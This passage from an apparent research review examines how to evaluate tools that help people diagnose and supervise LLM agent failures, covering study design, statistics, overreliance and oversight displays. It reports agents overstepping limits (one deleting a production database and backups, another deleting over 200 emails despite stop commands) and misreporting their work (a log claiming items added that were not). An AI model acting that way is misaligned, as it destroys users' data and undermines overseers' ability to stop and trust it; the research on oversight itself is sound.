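Participants should resemble the operators that the study's claim is about. Sheng and colleagues recruited people who had built multi-agent systems. In Hutter and Pradel's study, two of the six people in each group had no prior knowledge of language-model agents, and none of the participants had developed the agents they debugged. The results therefore apply more to newcomers than to developers who know an agent's code.

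Participants' experience can affect the results more than the tool does. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes introduced a silent defect. Python beginners resolved 17% of these defects, and advanced programmers resolved 57%.

Hutter and Pradel assigned people to groups according to their background to keep experience from skewing the comparison. This balances the recorded characteristics, but it gives the researchers some choice over who gets the new tool. It is safer to pair people with similar experience and toss a coin within each pair. Johnson and colleagues similarly randomised participants within subgroups of similar people, called strata.

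### Choosing runs with a known cause

Researchers can either collect natural failures, which means someone has to work out their causes, or plant faults. Planted faults can be too easy to recognise. In the XAgen study, for example, one was a web page without its styling, which participants could see at a glance.

Sheng and colleagues ran Magentic-One on 50 questions and chose four of its failures that seemed about equally difficult. Failures could also come from RootSE, a benchmark of failed coding runs that *TrajAudit* (2026) introduces to test whether a method can find the earliest decisive error. However, the model that writes the explanations may have seen published runs in training. Johnson and colleagues used an unpublished program for this reason.

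A handful of runs is rarely enough, because difficulty can vary widely. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people resolved 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. Johnson and colleagues used two sets of warnings, which people classified correctly 41% and 64% of the time. The difference between versions of SAFE was much smaller, with 46% correct for the old version and 53% for the new one. If everyone had used the new version with the easier set, that version would have looked far better than it was.

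Some of the runs should contain no failure. Otherwise, participants know that something went wrong and never have to decide whether to look for it. Successful runs also reveal false alarms, such as a participant blaming a harmless detour. Dissanayake and colleagues included correct code, silent defects and visible failures. In the controlled experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, half of the agents' answers were correct.

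Researchers can establish the cause of a natural failure by having two people diagnose it independently, then rerunning the agent several times with and without a correction to the suspected step. If two adjacent steps are equally defensible, the answer key should list both as correct. It should also list the cause separately from the step, because a participant may name the right step for the wrong reason.

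Whoever grades the answers shouldn't know which tool the participant used. In Johnson and colleagues' study, two people graded proposed fixes without knowing this. They practised on 15 answers, revised their instructions, and then gave the same grade to 16 of the next 20. In the AgentStepper study, one researcher drafted a grading scheme and another helped refine it. Such a scheme makes the scores more consistent, but a grader who knows which tool each participant used could still favour one.

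### What to compare the tool with

A fair baseline is whatever operators would otherwise use. Hutter and Pradel let the participants with raw logs choose their own file viewer, and all of them chose a code editor with a search function. Sheng and colleagues used a version of their own tool, DiLLS, with the summaries removed. That baseline isolates the effect of the summaries, but it doesn't show whether DiLLS is better than what developers already have.

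Developers can also paste a trace into a chatbot, so a new tool should have to beat a plain explanation written by a language model. Joshi included this comparison, but participants used different chatbots, while the tool always used GPT-4.1. Using the same model in both conditions would show more clearly what the tool's structure and diagrams add.

Part of the benefit of an explanation may come from the answer it contains. In Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment, people judged 46% of the meals correctly without the AI, 68% when they saw only its answer, and 74% when they also saw an explanation. The answer accounted for 22 of the 28 percentage points gained. For a debugging tool, the equivalent answer-only condition gives just the number of the suspected step. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) added a condition with recommendations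 but no explanations after a pilot study with five people.

Comparing people's accuracy with the tool's own is also useful. The simulated AI was right about 75% of the meals, so people with explanations did no better than if they had always accepted its advice. If a tool names the right step in half of the runs, and so do people using it, they may be copying its answers. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing explanations with ones written by people, which shows how much room for improvement remains.

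A study should include misleading explanations too, because real tools produce them. Suppose a correct explanation raises people's accuracy by G percentage points compared with the baseline, and a wrong one lowers it by H. If a share a of the tool's explanations is correct, the average gain is

aG − (1 − a)H.

The tool improves users' accuracy overall only if a > H/(G + H), where a is the share of cases in which its explanation is correct, G is the average gain in accuracy from a correct explanation, and H is the average loss from an incorrect one. With G = 30 and H = 20, the tool has to be right in more than 40% of cases. Researchers who measure G and H separately can estimate how the tool would perform if its error rate changed. They couldn't do this from a single average, and they couldn't measure H in a study with only correct explanations.

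Explanations that researchers write by hand can easily be too good. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* used handmade annotations, but the researchers followed the trace even where it was wrong, so if the agent had falsely reported meeting a requirement, the display showed it as met.

### Training, order and time

Before using DiLLS, participants had a 5-minute tutorial and 15 minutes of practice. Sheng and colleagues describe no comparable session for the baseline, a chronological log. A log needs less introduction, but the 20 minutes with DiLLS may also have taught participants what failures in multi-agent systems look like. Hutter and Pradel gave both groups a three-minute explanation of their tools and three minutes to try them. Equal times seem fairer, but three minutes may be too short to learn an unfamiliar debugger. It would be better for everyone to practise until they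 can complete the same simple exercise, such as finding a named step and opening its full text.

Johnson and colleagues' preliminary study shows that carry-over between tools can be hard to interpret. Twenty people judged whether security warnings were real. Half began with a prototype that explained the warnings, and half began with Qodana, a standard tool.

| Group | Correct with its first tool | Correct with its second tool |
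|---|---|---|
| Prototype first | 52% (prototype) | 56% (Qodana) |
| Qodana first | 24% (Qodana) | 30% (prototype) |

Johnson and colleagues conclude that the order in which people used the tools mattered more than which tool they used. But the people who began with the prototype may have been better at the task, or the explanations may have taught them something they then used with Qodana. In the second case, the prototype helped, but comparing each person's two scores would hide the benefit. Balancing the order can't remove a lasting effect like this, so researchers who expect one should give each person only one tool.

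Researchers also need to balance the order and pairing of materials across participants. Johnson and colleagues' main study used four groups, so that each version of SAFE came first equally often and was paired equally often with each set of warnings. Sheng and colleagues had four runs, which make 12 possible ordered pairs, and gave each of their 12 participants a different pair. An exploratory study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* instead used different tasks for each of its three displays. People recognised between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers, depending on the display, but the tasks may have caused the difference.

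A pilot study is needed to set a time limit. Johnson and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for five warnings and told people they didn't have to finish. The median decision took 3.5 minutes, so five at that pace would have taken nearly 18 minutes. As a result, people recorded only 124 of the 240 possible decisions. The median time fell from 5.1 minutes for the first warning to 1.2 minutes for the fourth. Practice may explain part of that drop, but slow participants also never reached the fourth warning.

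A pilot can also expose problems with recording. Johnson and colleagues' form didn't record the time per warning, and half of the proposed fixes were missing from it, so the researchers had to reconstruct both from transcripts. They had also generated all the explanations in advance, so the comparison excluded waiting time. That is reasonable in a study of how people read explanations, but it would overstate the benefit of a tool that takes five minutes to produce a diagnosis at work.

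### Ranking the outcomes

The outcomes in this table run from the weakest evidence of a correct diagnosis to the strongest:

| Outcome | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which tool people would choose | Whether it helped them |
| Confidence | How sure people are of a diagnosis | Whether the diagnosis is right |
| Reported load | How demanding the work felt | Whether people skipped necessary checks |
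| Predicting the agent's behaviour | Whether people know what the agent tends to do | Whether they can explain a particular failure |
| Locating the fault | Whether people name the decisive error | Whether they know why it happened |
| Proposing a fix | Whether people can turn a cause into a repair | Whether the repair works |
| A fix that works when rerun | Whether the change rescues the run | Whether it worked for the reason given |

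The weaker outcomes are still worth measuring. Developers may abandon a tool they dislike, even if it makes their diagnoses more accurate, and high reported load can explain why people gave up. But none of the first three outcomes can replace checking participants' diagnoses against the answer key.

Many studies stop before the last row. Sheng and colleagues asked people to suggest solutions but had no time to let them change the system. In Joshi's study, two experts rated the proposed fixes, but experts can rate a proposal highly just because it sounds right. Rerunning the agent is a harder test, but a successful rerun doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right, and a participant with the right diagnosis may write an instruction that doesn't work. A study should therefore record both the diagnosis and the result of the rerun.

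### What AgentStepper's counts can support

Even with good outcome measures, a small study may not support a firm conclusion. Hutter and Pradel tested AgentStepper's advantage in finding bugs (6 of 10 attempts against 2 of 12) with the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two groups by ranking their results. Applied to all 22 attempts, this test gives a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the tool had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

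The Mann-Whitney calculation uses an approximation that can be poor for counts this small. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting every possible outcome. There are 319,770 ways to choose which 8 of the 22 attempts succeed, and 23,760 of them give a split no more likely than the observed one, so p = 23,760/319,770, or about 0.07. The result is therefore significant under the Mann-Whitney test but not under Fisher's exact test.

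Both calculations also treat the 22 attempts as if they came from 22 people, but 11 people each looked for two bugs. Someone good at debugging will tend to find both, so a second attempt by the same person adds less information than an attempt by a new person. Analyzing each bug separately avoids this problem. For each bug, 3 of 5 people with AgentStepper succeeded, compared with 1 of 6 with the logs (Fisher's test, p = 0.24).

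Another solution is to score each person by the number of bugs they found (0, 1 or 2). Hutter and Pradel state that different people found the two bugs, but not how many people found both. An exact test on the scores gives a p-value of about 0.05 if one person in the AgentStepper group found both, and 0.12 if two people did. AgentStepper may well help people find bugs, but the evidence is too weak to show that it does.

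Dissanayake and colleagues handled a similar problem more carefully. They compared how often people resolved a silent defect immediately after a visible failure with how often they did so when a correct task came in between. Fisher's test on the individual tasks gave p = 0.023. A permutation test that shuffled whole participants between the groups, keeping each person's results together, gave p = 0.046. The researchers based their conclusion on the permutation test because some people had contributed more than one task.

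Hutter and Pradel also don't mention correcting for their 15 workload comparisons. If the tool made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Their three significant results are more than chance would usually produce, but ratings from the same person tend to rise and fall together, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

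The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here 0.05/15 = 0.0033. With six people in one group and five in the other, the lowest p-value an exact Mann-Whitney test can produce is 0.0043. Even if everyone with AgentStepper had reported less frustration than everyone with the logs, the difference would not have been significant after the correction. A small study should therefore choose one main outcome in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

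### How many people a study needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. In a paired design, in which everyone uses both tools, the number of people needed is roughly

n = 7.85/d²,

where d is the average difference between a person's two scores, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The 7.85 comes from combining 80% power with a significance threshold of 0.05. Small studies need a few more people than the formula suggests, and the table allows for this:

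| Size of the effect (d) | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.3 | 90 |
| 0.18 | about 240 |

If each person uses just one tool, a study with 12 people in two equal groups has 80% power only for very large effects, about 1.8 standard deviations or more.

The smallest effect in the table comes from the controlled experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Its 12 participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the usual display and 77% with a new one, a standardised effect of 0.18. The researchers standardised it slightly differently, but the two versions agree if people's scores with the two displays are moderately correlated. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. The researchers acknowledge the low power and report the interval for every effect, so readers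 can see how little the study rules out.

An interval is equally useful for a promising result. Johnson and colleagues report in their abstract that the odds of a correct fix were 2.6 times higher with the new version of SAFE, but the interval runs from 0.93 to 7.09, which includes 1, the value for no difference. They also found no clear difference in how well people classified the warnings, and they rightly call that result uninformative instead of concluding that the two versions are equally good.

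### A complete protocol

Suppose a team has built a tool that marks a step in a coding agent's trace as the suspected cause of a failure, explains why in two sentences and links to the evidence. The team could test it as follows.

**Claim.** Developers correctly diagnose more failed runs with the tool than with a plain explanation written by the same language model.

**Participants.** The team recruits 90 professional developers who use a coding agent every week and did not help build the tool or the agent. The team uses a short exercise to confirm that they can read a trace.

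**Runs.** The team collects nine traces of 20 to 40 steps from unpublished projects. The visible tests pass in all nine, so an error message can't show participants which runs failed. The runs form three sets, each with the same composition:

| Run | What the tool and the plain explanation report |
|---|---|
| Failed | Both identify the decisive error |
| Failed | Both blame the same wrong step |
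| Successful | Both report no failure |

Half of the diagnoses of failed runs are therefore wrong, which is close to the error rate of the best attribution methods on short logs. Choosing runs on which the two explanations agree keeps the comparison fair, but the study then tests how the tool presents a diagnosis, not how often its diagnoses are right. The team has to measure accuracy separately on a larger collection of runs.

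To establish the true cause of each failure, two developers diagnose the run independently. The team then reruns the agent ten times with the suspected step corrected and ten times with it unchanged. It keeps the run in the study if at least eight corrected reruns and at most two uncorrected reruns succeed. It tests any plausible earlier step in the same way.

Each participant works under three conditions: a searchable trace alone, the trace with the plain explanation, and the trace with the tool. All three use the same viewer.

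**Order.** The three conditions can be ordered in six ways, and the sets of runs can be rotated among them in three ways, which gives 18 sequences. Five people are randomly assigned to each sequence. The order of runs within a set is random.

**Training.** All participants receive the same ten-minute introduction to the agent. Before each condition, they practise on a separate trace until they can find a named step and open its full text. The researchers tell them that some runs succeeded and that explanations can be wrong.

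**Time.** Participants have up to ten minutes per run, or 90 minutes in all, and can finish early. The team first tests this limit on six people and leaves their results out of the analysis.

**Questions.** For each run, participants say whether the agent did what the user asked. If it didn't, they name the step where it went wrong, explain the cause, propose a change and rate their confidence. They don't think aloud. After each condition, they fill in the NASA-TLX questionnaire. At the end of the study, they say which condition they preferred.

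The main outcome is whether the participant's diagnosis is correct. A diagnosis counts as correct if the participant recognises the failure, names an accepted step and gives the cause in the answer key. Two graders mark every answer without knowing which condition it came from.

**Other outcomes.** The team counts false alarms in successful runs and records how often people accept the wrong step. It also reruns the agent from a saved checkpoint, ten times with each distinct fix and ten times without it. The person who applies the fix doesn't know which study condition it came from.

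The team publishes its analysis plan before recruiting anyone. The team then compares the tool with the plain explanation, using a regression that accounts for differences in participants' skill and in the difficulty of the runs. It reports the difference between the two in percentage points with a 95% confidence interval, gives separate estimates for correct and misleading explanations, and labels all other comparisons as exploratory.

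The number of participants follows from the power calculation. Each person diagnoses two failed runs per condition. If about half of the diagnoses are correct and the results are roughly independent, the difference between a person's averages in two conditions has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points. A study with 90 people can detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, or 15 points. With only 36 people, two for each sequence, it could reliably detect only gains of about 25 points or more.

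## Why faster diagnosis need not be more accurate

A tool can help people diagnose failures faster and more confidently without helping them find more errors. One reason is overreliance, which means accepting an agent's output or an explanation when it is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reports three studies in which this problem arose. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files.

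### Errors missed in a full trace

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI's ordinary interface, which shows the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each person ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes from a website, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They could change the plan or take over the browser at any time. Even so, the person and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10, and the aquarium savings in 10 of 12.

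Most of the errors were small. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, according to the log, the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two.

Many participants looked mainly at the final answer or opened the trace only if the answer seemed unlikely. One noticed that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

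### Three shorter displays

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand, each linked to annotated screenshots. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used the displays to judge answers the agent had already produced. The full trace was always available.

| Display | What it contained | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time per answer |
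|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, as boxes joined by arrows | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short written justification with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

An assumption is a choice the agent made that the user hadn't specified, such as pricing a museum membership without guests. The specification revealed the most errors, but it took the longest, and its users consulted the full trace more often than users of the other displays.

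The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments, and the tasks differed from display to display.

On average, participants liked the specification best and the flowchart least of the three displays. But eight participants ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, and they put the original trace first because of its detail, although people in the first study had missed many errors with it.

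### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The third study tested an interface that combined the most promising features. It kept the trace and added requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick if it was completed, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown or a red cross if it was contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

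| Outcome | Original interface | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per judgment | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

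Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare effects measured in different units. For two separate sets of results, the formula is

g = (M₁ − M₂)/s × (1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)),

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the standard deviation of the two sets combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of results. The last factor corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. In the third row, the difference is 230 − 271 = −41 seconds and the standard deviation is about 62 seconds, which gives −0.67. The correction, with 13 judgments in each set, reduces this to −0.65. The minus sign means that people were faster with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

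The small gain in accuracy comes from two judgments. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 with the original. The published averages also imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. The entire gain came from their accepting two more right answers with the new interface.

People's confidence also became less useful for spotting errors. With the original interface, their average confidence was 5.05 when they rightly accepted an answer and 3.64 when they wrongly accepted one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. Rechecking only the answers they felt unsure about would have caught some errors with the original interface, but probably few with the new one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed, since the ticks could reflect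 false claims in the trace.

The evidence for greater speed is weaker than the effect of −0.65 suggests. The effect's interval includes zero, and the comparison covers only the errors participants found, which may have come from different people and tasks in the two conditions. Many participants also used the browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the interfaces.

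### Confident approval of faulty code

Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in programming. Their 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning an error that triggered no failed test or other warning. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

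When the checks failed, participants readily recognised the problem. A comment described it, and they couldn't finish until the checks passed. But they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). After 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time was presumably spent correcting the code. Even so, completion time would be a misleading measure of this agent's interface, because people missed the defect in many of the fastest tasks.

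Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect but missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the task where they fixed the defect. But a person who generally gave high ratings hadn't necessarily checked more than one who gave low ratings.

The researchers also looked for physical signs of good checking. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people's eyes stopped on fewer spots per minute when they fixed the defect (147) than when they didn't (167). The difference reversed among the 16 people with one success and one failure, so it couldn't serve as a general warning. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish success from failure either, but pauses in typing did. People went without typing for 62% of the time when they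 fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, which a tool that counted clicks and keystrokes would record as inactivity.

### Where the checks went wrong

Most participants did more than run the supplied checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each of the 71 tasks:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
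| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have exposed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. Asking the agent to "check the code" left it to decide what might be wrong, even though the request looked like verification.

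Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although they were no more likely to make additional checks. Their checks were better targeted, and they more often understood the results. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the improvement, as one participant began to think there might be a trap in the tasks. Average confidence hardly changed.

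A visible failure also made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so how quickly the effect fades is uncertain.

### Reasonable plans and hidden errors

In the study of the three displays, people who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by pointing to the agent's process. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done something similar. But a reasonable process is weak evidence that an answer is right, because an agent can make mistakes while carrying out a good plan. An unreasonable process is still a good reason to doubt an answer. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent never checked one of the criteria, whether a reviewer had a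 child.

Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and its process looks reasonable in 90% of the runs with right answers and 70% of those with wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process then raises the probability that the answer is right from 50% to only 56% (0.45/0.80).

In the run about the 1977 Yankees, the agent misread the batting table, but a flowchart of the run would still look sensible. Its boxes might read "open the batting table", "find the player with the most walks" and "report his at bats", and none of them would reveal the mistake. A box labelled "find ticket prices" would also look the same whether the agent had found the child's price at the aquarium or estimated it. A participant who preferred the specification said it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other displays conveyed unjustified confidence.

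The mere presence of evidence can also reassure people. Some participants accepted wrong answers because the display contained evidence for every criterion they could think of. When several screenshots supported one claim, some people didn't open them all. Others checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

### When checking seems worth the effort

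People sometimes know that they aren't checking carefully. Before the coding study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Interviewees described checking less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had done well so far. One participant in the coding study said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to need as much effort.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat reliance on AI as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefits. A person can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, or spend effort on verifying it or doing the task alone. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes the answer much easier to verify.

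Let p be the probability that an agent's answer is wrong, q the probability that a check reveals the error, and L the time lost if the error goes unnoticed. A check saves p × q × L on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that.

| Situation | p | q | L | Expected saving | Time to check | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole trace | 20% | 80% | 30 min | 4.8 min | 10 min | No |
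| Following links to the evidence | 20% | 80% | 30 min | 4.8 min | 2 min | Yes |
| Reading the whole trace when an error is costly | 20% | 80% | 120 min | 19.2 min | 10 min | Yes |
| Following links, with links that reveal fewer errors | 20% | 30% | 30 min | 1.8 min | 2 min | No |
| Following links, as seen by someone who thinks errors are rare | 5% | 80% | 30 min | 1.2 min | 2 min | No |

Faster checking explains the difference between the first two rows. In the fourth row, the check is just as quick, but it finds too few errors to justify the two minutes it takes. In the last row, the agent is still wrong 20% of the time, so the check would save 4.8 minutes on average, but the person underestimates the risk and skips it. An interface that makes checking easier can therefore also discourage it by raising the person's confidence.

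Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. People had to pick the real exit out of four, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions the AI also highlighted its path, which went through a wall when its answer was wrong. The highlighting reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no difference in small ones, which people could easily solve themselves. The researchers had also expected it to help in medium-sized mazes, but found no clear effect.

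The form of the explanation mattered as well. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right"), people overrelied on it more than when it highlighted the path, and about as much as when it gave no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Raising the payment for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, which supports the idea that people weigh the benefits of checking too.

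These results set a high standard for explanations of agents. A highlighted path lets people verify the answer completely, because any path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall must be right. Few explanations of an agent's work can be checked this fully. A link to the batting table comes close, since the reader can compare the table with the number the agent reported. But verifying a paragraph about why the agent trusted one website over another could take as long as doing the research again.

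### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. The first kind made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, then let them revise. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third made them click a button to see it.

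| People who chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%, but people with forcing still did much worse than people without any AI. Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference, and Vasconcelos and colleagues note that it also made people less likely to follow correct advice. Forcing is therefore most useful when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

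People found the system more complex with forcing, but they didn't find the task harder. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do on questions where its advice was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got the complete replacement right 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. The gain for other people was small enough to be due to chance.

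Forcing someone to guess first takes seconds when the question is about a meal, but an operator who had to diagnose a 71-message run before seeing a tool's diagnosis would do all the work the tool was supposed to save. A quicker version would ask the operator to write down what a right answer must satisfy, or to predict the next step, before showing what the agent did. Khanna and colleagues' review procedure for game-playing agents, which included such a prediction, helped people find more bugs but took longer.

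### Requirements, assumptions and links

Lists of requirements and assumptions can prompt people to make checks they would otherwise miss. This could help with the most common problem in the coding study, which was that checks were too general to expose the defect. For the refund task, a list might include "a refund reduces the total" and mark it as untested. The programmer would then know what to test, though they would still have to devise the test.

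People can also rely on a list instead of thinking. In the study of the combined interface, one participant accepted an answer because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. This is the same mistake as trusting an answer because the process seems reasonable, since the answer may still not meet a sensible requirement. A tool would be safer if it marked a requirement as complete only after a test or a comparison with the source, and otherwise labeled the requirement's status as the agent's own report.

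Links to evidence reduce the work of checking without requiring people to accept a verdict. Participants valued them, and one who had struggled to find a detail in a crowded screenshot found the highlighting especially helpful. But links lead only to evidence that a person or system has selected, and several participants still wanted a search engine to check whether the agent had missed a better source. Even the right evidence isn't always enough. In the coding study, people failed to recognise the defect in 5 of the 35 tasks in which they had produced evidence of it.

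All of these additions take time to read. Participants found the combined interface hard to learn and still felt overwhelmed by the amount of material. The interface may be useful to someone reviewing one important answer, but using it to check a restaurant's opening hours could easily take longer than looking them up.

### Whether flowcharts help

The flowchart's poor result is compatible with evidence that people like diagrams. Participants who tested XAgen for Wang and colleagues liked its flowchart best, and *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents diagrams of a model's reasoning as useful, based partly on interviews with 16 people. The XAgen ratings and the interviews record what people thought of the diagrams, but they don't show whether people found more errors with them. The poor result does seem to conflict with Joshi's work, which reported large benefits from reports that included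 diagrams.

Opinions can even be misleading. Xinru Wang, who led the XAgen study, later led a much larger comparison, reported in *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). In it, 204 people solved puzzles, read a language model's reasoning as either text or a graph, and could then revise their answers. The text and the graph contained the same information, and the reasoning was wrong for 5 of the 15 puzzles.

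| Effect of the graph compared with text | Logic puzzles in words | Visual pattern puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasoning that people corrected | 13 points more | 23 points less |
| Satisfaction | Lower | Higher |
| Reported task load | Higher | Higher |

In the visual puzzles, people were less accurate with the graph, even though they were more satisfied and spent less time on each question (28 seconds against 37). They were less satisfied with the graph where it helped them.

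*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence in favour of diagrams. In the study, 125 students checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Students using an interactive graph judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for plain text, and were also better at naming the faulty step (85.2% against 66.1%). However, nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. The result for naming the step is more convincing because guessing wouldn't have produced it.

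The diagram itself may account for little of the improvement. Two other interactive formats, one with text and one resembling computer code, also did better than plain text, and the diagram wasn't significantly better than either. All three formats had coloured variables and a summary of the problem.

The type of task probably explains more of the conflict than the audience does. In the mathematics problems and logic puzzles, readers could find the error by examining the diagram's statements and the connections between them. In the visual puzzles, they had to compare the diagram with a picture, and in the agent's flowchart, they had to compare a box with a web page. A diagram seems to help when it contains the evidence needed to spot the error, and to mislead when it only gives a tidy summary of work done elsewhere.

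How much a diagram helps also depends on who is using it. In the logic puzzles, the graph mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. In the study of the three displays, some people liked the flowchart best and others liked it least. A developer looking for a broken connection between agents may need something different from a user deciding whether to believe an answer. Nobody has yet compared the same diagram across these groups.

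Researchers could test the explanation based on the task by giving people two kinds of flowchart for the same runs. One would label each step, and the other would also show what the agent read and produced, such as the relevant rows of the batting table beside the number it reported. Some runs should have a bad plan and others a good plan badly carried out. If the explanation is right, both kinds of flowchart should reveal the bad plans, but only the more detailed kind should help much with errors such as the misread table.

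## Explanations for people supervising running agents

Someone supervising a running agent has to understand it while it keeps acting, often before there is any sign of failure. They usually have other work to do or other agents to watch, and some of the agent's actions can't be undone. A developer reading a finished trace, by contrast, can take an hour over it, and a wrong conclusion does no further damage to the run.

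An explanation can prevent harm only if the supervisor notices it, understands it and stops the agent before the action takes effect. Sometimes there isn't time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another of the paper's cases, an alignment director at Meta saw an agent deleting her email, but the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. A better explanation wouldn't have helped her, because she already understood what was happening.

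### Situation awareness and agent transparency

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Mica Endsley's widely used account divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues based their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model on these levels. The model, described in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), sets out what an agent's display should show its supervisor at each level. The last column below gives a hypothetical display for the website run at step 10.

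| SAT level | What the display shows | Website run, step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: What the agent is doing | Its current state, goals and plans | "Writing the home page. Current folder: home." |
| 2: Why | Its reasoning and the constraints it is considering | "The task asks for a website inside the repository." |
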